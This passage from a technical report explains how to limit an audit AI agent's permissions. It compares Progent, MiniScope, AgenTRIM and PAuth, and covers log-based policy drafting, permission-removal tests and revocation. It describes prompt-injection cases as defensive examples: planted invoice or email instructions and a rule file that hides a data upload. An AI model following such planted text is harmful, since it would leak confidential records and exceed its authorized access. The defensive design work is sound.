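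Iyer and Suresh Babu's method keeps a high-risk tool hidden until the system has trusted evidence that someone authorized its use. In their tests, this stopped planted text from triggering the hidden tools, but it failed when an attacker could use the text to forge the evidence. The audit schedule relies on dates and human signatures, which an attacker can't forge through an invoice.

The agent has permission to open documents all day but needs it for only some of its work. If the agent is reconciling cash when it calls `open_document`, the call should fail. The software can check this only if it has a record of which audit test is in progress. The program that assigns the tests should supply that record, because the agent could name whichever test would justify the call.

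The call takes an entry number and a file name. The software checks that the entry is the one under test and that the release program copied the file for that entry. Suppose the invoice contains a planted instruction to open another supplier's contract, which is in the folder because it supports a different sampled entry. The storage policy would allow the agent to read the contract, but the argument check would block the call. If there is a good reason to see another document, the agent can request it from the release program, which logs the request.

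The invoice probably shows the supplier's bank account number, which the payables view deliberately leaves out, so returning the whole invoice would undo that restriction. The release program can black out bank and contact details when it copies the document, while keeping the supplier's name, the date, the items and the amounts for the test. Automatic redaction will miss some details, especially on scanned pages, so a human auditor should check a few copies each quarter.

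The audit agent can't delegate, so the software should refuse any call from a helper agent. If the manufacturer later used a separate model to read each invoice and return the figures, that helper should be able to open one file and do nothing else. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design in which the system limits permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output, and no sub-agent can exceed that limit. An instruction planted in an invoice would not be able to raise the limit, because the agent would read it after the limit was set.

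Surapani and colleagues also want each call checked in light of earlier ones, because calls that are harmless alone can leak data in sequence. At the manufacturer, the ticket tool could reject any question that contains a long passage from a document the agent has opened.

Surapani and colleagues explain that a check is harder to bypass when it runs close to the data than when it runs close to the model, but it has less information about the task and can often identify only the calling account. The manufacturer therefore needs checks in both places. A small program between the agent and its tools can check the test in progress and the arguments, and the storage service can enforce the dates and the folder even if that program fails. The team may have to write the program itself. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which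 tools an agent has but don't, by default, authorize each call.

### Four systems that limit an agent's calls

Four papers describe systems that apply limits like these automatically: *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond OAuth*, which introduces PAuth.

| System | What its policy limits | What produces the policy | Where it checks calls |
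|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tools and their arguments | A language model, from the user's task; people can add fixed rules | Between the agent and its tools |
| MiniScope | OAuth scopes | A solver, from the agent's plan; the user approves the result | Between the agent and the services it uses |
| AgenTRIM | The tools available at each step | An advance audit of the tools, then a filter at each step | In the agent's software, as it runs |
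| PAuth | Exact calls, including their values | A language model at each service, from the user's signed task | At each service |

Progent is the closest match to the argument check on the invoice. In the paper's notation, slightly simplified, the rule would be:

```
allow open_document when { entry == 18204 and file match "2026-Q3/18204/.*" }
```

The text after `match` is a pattern that covers every file in that entry's folder. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then works out whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. A change takes effect automatically only if:

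A(new rules) ⊆ A(old rules)

Any other change needs someone's approval, so the model that proposes the changes cannot widen the agent's access on its own, even if it has read planted text.

Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% of the time with Progent. The agent completed its ordinary tasks about as often with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, the attack rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results are for a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

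The AgentDojo result doesn't test the audit agent's main risk, because the researchers let every task use the reading tools they considered non-sensitive. The audit agent mostly reads confidential records, so the hard part is deciding which reads to allow. Progent's standard refusal message would also need changing, because it instructs the agent to try other tools or arguments. The audit agent should instead record the gap and continue with other tests.

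MiniScope limits which OAuth scopes an agent holds. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a solver chooses a set of scopes that covers all of them at the lowest total cost:

total cost = cost₁ × x₁ + cost₂ × x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the agent gets that scope and 0 if it does not. A scope's weight is the number of operations it allows. In the earlier example of reading invoices and then payments, the solver would pick the purchasing scope, which has a weight of 3, over the other two, whose weights total 4. The user can then allow the chosen scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. MiniScope keeps the real passwords and tokens, so the agent can't bypass MiniScope and call the services directly.

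Zhu and colleagues measured how small MiniScope's grants are, not how many attacks it stops. They generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. Commercial models that chose the scopes themselves matched MiniScope's solver only 70% to 83% of the time. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, only offered tools for reading messages but had permission to modify and delete them.

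Xu points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the solver's answer is the only optimal one. Counting operations also gives a harmless read the same weight as a dangerous write. MiniScope can use other weights, so a team that mainly fears changes could weight each write at 100 and each read at 1. For the audit agent, the solver would be most useful before the run, to check the scopes the security team chose by hand.

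AgenTRIM checks in advance what each tool does, whereas MiniScope assumes that tools do no more than their descriptions suggest. AgenTRIM then limits which tools the agent can use at each step. Surapani and colleagues report that its evaluation used AgentDojo's attack tasks. The advance check would be useful at the manufacturer even without the rest of the system, because it might reveal that closing a ticket also posts a journal entry.

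PAuth is the strictest of the four because a service accepts a call only if the user's task implies it, down to the exact values. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the card balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text of the task, and each bank's own language model translates it into the calls the bank should expect. If Citi reports a balance of $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay anyone else, Chase asks the user first. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it on the way to Chase.

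In the tests, PAuth stopped all 634 calls that departed from the user's task. The agent completed all 100 tasks without extra approval when the researchers had written out every detail, but only 71 when the tasks kept their original wording. The other 29 depended on something the services couldn't predict, such as the contents of a file.

An audit has the same difficulty, because nobody knows on day 1 which 150 entries the agent will choose. The head of internal audit could sign a second task on day 5 listing the entry numbers, and the document store could use the list to determine which invoices the agent should open. But it couldn't determine in advance which other documents the agent would need to investigate an unusual figure, so the agent would need approval for each one.

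These figures can't be used to rank the systems because the papers measured different things. A strict check can also do more harm than good. In a small banking test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), two recent models resisted all the attacks without any defense. Adding a strict list of permitted actions cut the share of ordinary tasks they completed from 100% to 80%, because the list blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. However, the test had only 20 attacks per model, and the models still made some of the calls the attacker wanted, which the gateway blocked. A wrongly refused call usually delays the audit agent's work, while a leak of unpublished results is irreversible.

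### When the policy itself is too broad

Progent, MiniScope and PAuth all derive their limits from a request. If the request is vague or someone has manipulated it, the policy may be too broad, and the system will enforce it as written. Surapani and colleagues raise this problem for PAuth, and Shi, He and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous tasks and mistaken approvals can give Progent's agents more permissions than they need.

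An example in the MiniScope paper shows how this could happen. A user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains a line telling the agent to delete the message afterwards and add that step to its plan. The solver correctly finds the smallest permission that covers both sending and deleting, which is full access to Gmail. The user in the example refuses, but a user who approved the request would give the agent the minimum access needed for the attacker's plan.

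The security team can write the audit agent's rules for each test from the audit plan, so the agent doesn't need a model to write its policy. Ordinary software can fill in details known only during the run, such as the sampled entry numbers. The team should also reject any test in the plan that doesn't name the data it needs.

If the manufacturer does use a model to write more specific rules, it should combine them with fixed rules written by people. Progent supports this, but it applies the model's rules to any call that the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid. The model's rules could therefore allow calls that are missing from a fixed list of permitted calls, so the team would have to forbid each dangerous call explicitly. If somebody forgets one, the account's own permissions still limit what the agent can do.

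### Finding unused permissions in the logs

Security teams usually look for excess access by comparing an account's permissions with its activity. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can draft a policy from that activity. An administrator selects a user or role and a date range, and the tool searches CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, for the account's calls in that period. The draft lists the services and operations the account used and leaves blanks where the administrator should name particular resources. After editing the draft, the administrator can use it to replace a broader policy.

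AWS's documentation has given 90 days as the longest period the tool can search, though the team should check that this is still the limit. The audit repeats every 91 days, so a 90-day search always misses one day of the cycle. The missing day is usually an idle one. But if an administrator drafts a policy on the morning of day 15, the last 90 full days run from day 16 of the previous cycle to day 14 of this one. The draft would leave out report submission, which the agent uses only on day 15, and the agent could lose that permission just before it needs it. (This assumes that the report queue also runs on AWS.)

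The best time to draft the policy is day 16, when the search covers the run that has just ended and the 75 idle days before it. Even then, the search covers only one of the four quarters. If the agent reads the list of accounting adjustments made outside the ledger only in January, when it audits the fourth quarter, those reads stay within the 90-day limit until April. For about 274 days of the 364-day audit year, or three-quarters of the time, a new draft would omit permission to read the list.

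The team can avoid this by drafting a policy after every run, keeping the drafts and combining the latest four:

used in a year = used in Q1 ∪ used in Q2 ∪ used in Q3 ∪ used in Q4

The symbol ∪ means the result includes everything in any of the sets. During the agent's first year, the team won't have four drafts to combine, so it has to rely on the audit plan. IAM Access Analyzer can also report permissions that have gone unused for a set period, which should be at least a year for this account.

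The tool doesn't cover queries in the PostgreSQL warehouse, and its drafts leave out operations on individual S3 files, which are most of what the agent does in AWS. The team itself has to turn on logging for those file operations, collect the warehouse's log, and compare the logged activity with the agent's permissions.

Even a complete log shows what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. If the agent read a salary table because another query timed out, or because an attacker had planted an instruction to do so, a policy built from its logs would authorize that access. Before accepting a draft policy, the team should therefore check each permission in it against the audit plan.

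### Testing what the agent can do without

A removal test shows whether an agent can finish its work without a particular permission. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for rule files, which contain project instructions for coding agents. An attacker can hide instructions in these files. In the paper's example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. The upload needs separate permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server.

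Aletheia uses a language model to list the permissions that a rule file requests. It runs the task once with all of them, then once without each, so n permissions take n + 1 runs. Every run starts from the same files, and the agent still sees the full instructions. Aletheia counts a permission as unnecessary for the task if:

- the agent completes the task with all the permissions;
- the agent completes the task without this one; and
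- removing it really does reduce what the agent can do.

The last condition matters because permissions can overlap. If the audit account had the `pg_read_all_data` role, the agent could still read the journal after losing its permission on the journal view. It would then pass the test, and the team could wrongly conclude that the agent didn't need the journal.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22. But the evaluation used only one model and one task, renaming a function, which needs so few permissions that almost anything an attacker added was likely to be unnecessary. An audit needs far more access, and it is harder to check that an audit succeeded than that a function was renamed.

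The manufacturer can run removal tests on copies of closed quarters during the agent's idle days. With nine permissions, each quarter takes ten runs. By the pilot's standard, the agent passes if it finds at least 18 of 20 planted errors, so it can pass without seeing any invoices if only two of the errors require one to find. For each of the six read permissions, human auditors should therefore plant at least three errors that the agent can find only with that permission, which uses 18 of the 20. They can test the three write permissions by checking that the agent saved its workpapers, asked its questions and submitted its report. Every figure must still refer to the query behind it.

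An agent won't give the same result every time. Suppose it passes 90% of runs when it has everything it needs, and 10% of runs, by luck, when it lacks something. A single run would then mislead the team 10% of the time in either case. If the team does five runs and goes by the majority, the chance of a wrong answer is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Five runs of each version come to 50 runs per quarter, or 200 a year. The team can reduce this by testing each removal once and repeating only the tests that the agent passes, because the team would remove a permission only after a pass. If the agent fails by chance, it keeps an unnecessary permission until the next test. For an audit with a deadline, that is less harmful than removing a permission the agent needs.

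The team should remove a permission only if the agent can do without it in all four quarters. The agent needs the list of adjustments only in the fourth quarter, so a team that tested only the third could remove access to it in October and cause an access error in January. Testing four ordinary quarters won't reveal even rarer needs, such as checking the accounts of a company that the manufacturer has just bought.

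Testing one permission at a time can also mislead if the agent can use either of two permissions for the same job. Suppose the posting log and the invoices both show who approved each entry. The agent could do the approval test with access to either, but it needs at least one. Shi, Chen and colleagues likewise warn that being able to remove any one of several permissions doesn't mean all of them can be removed. After removing one permission, the team should therefore repeat the tests before removing another.

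All nine permissions are probably necessary, since the team chose each one for particular audit tests. With this method, the team may find more excess access within them. For instance, it could cut the posting log's history from four quarters to two and check whether the agent still finds the people who rarely post.

### The review after each run

On day 16, the security team and the head of internal audit should compare the agent's permissions with the logs. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures the authorization that agents still hold after using it, distinguishes least privilege over an agent's whole working life from checking each call correctly. At the manufacturer, every call in a run might be legitimate even if a permission stayed on a week too long.

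The reviewers need two lists:

unused = granted − used

unplanned = used − planned

Anything on the unplanned list needs an explanation before the next run, because either the plan has a gap or the agent went beyond it. Anything on the unused list should expire unless someone records a reason, their name and an end date.

This is how the review might look after the run that begins on 12 October 2026:

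| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The agent never opened the list of adjustments. | Keep access until 25 January 2027, when the fourth-quarter audit ends. |
| The agent never read the earlier quarters' counts of entries per person. | Keep access for now and find out why the agent didn't use them. |
| The document folder stayed open for six days instead of five. | Accept this, because the head of internal audit approved the extra day. |
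| The pilot's key still works, but nobody has used it. | Delete the key immediately. |

The second finding is a reason to be cautious about removing unused permissions automatically. The agent needs those counts to find people who rarely post entries, so the unused permission may mean that it skipped the test. Removing the permission would make the grant match the logs, but it would also prevent the agent from running the test in later audits.

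After the review, the team should suspend the account for the 76 idle days instead of deleting it. Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that switching off its access doesn't also erase the record of what it did.

The agent has no reason to grant roles, so a single attempt should alert the security team immediately, without waiting for the review. Attempts to create keys or change a bucket policy should trigger the same alert. In PostgreSQL, the team should check that the agent holds no permission `WITH GRANT OPTION`, which would let it grant that permission to other accounts.

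The team also needs an alert whenever anyone grants the agent a role. People made all the changes in the earlier example of a hasty setup, so an alert on the agent's own actions wouldn't have caught any of them. The role alert should go to the head of internal audit as well as the security team, since otherwise the engineer who widened the access might be the only person to see it.

The team also has to test revocation, because nobody is likely to notice if it fails. On day 16, a script should try a harmless operation under each of the nine permissions, using the agent's last access token, any refresh token and any older keys. Every attempt should fail with a permission error. A timeout doesn't count, because the operation might have worked if the server had responded. The team should also run the script on day 6, when the seven active permissions should work and the ticket and report permissions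 should not. Otherwise a broken script could make it look as if the team had revoked everything.

During a pilot, the team should also practice an emergency shutdown by revoking the agent's access in the middle of a test and timing how long each system takes to refuse its requests. Surapani and colleagues list leaked credentials, unusual patterns of calls and signs of prompt injection among the reasons to revoke an agent's access. If the team only stops issuing new credentials, the agent can keep using its current one for up to an hour. If the warehouse takes five seconds to refuse the agent but the document store takes 40 minutes, the agent would have time to read every released invoice. A prepared rule that denies the agent's role all access to the document store's bucket would prevent this, and anyone on the security team should be able to switch it on.
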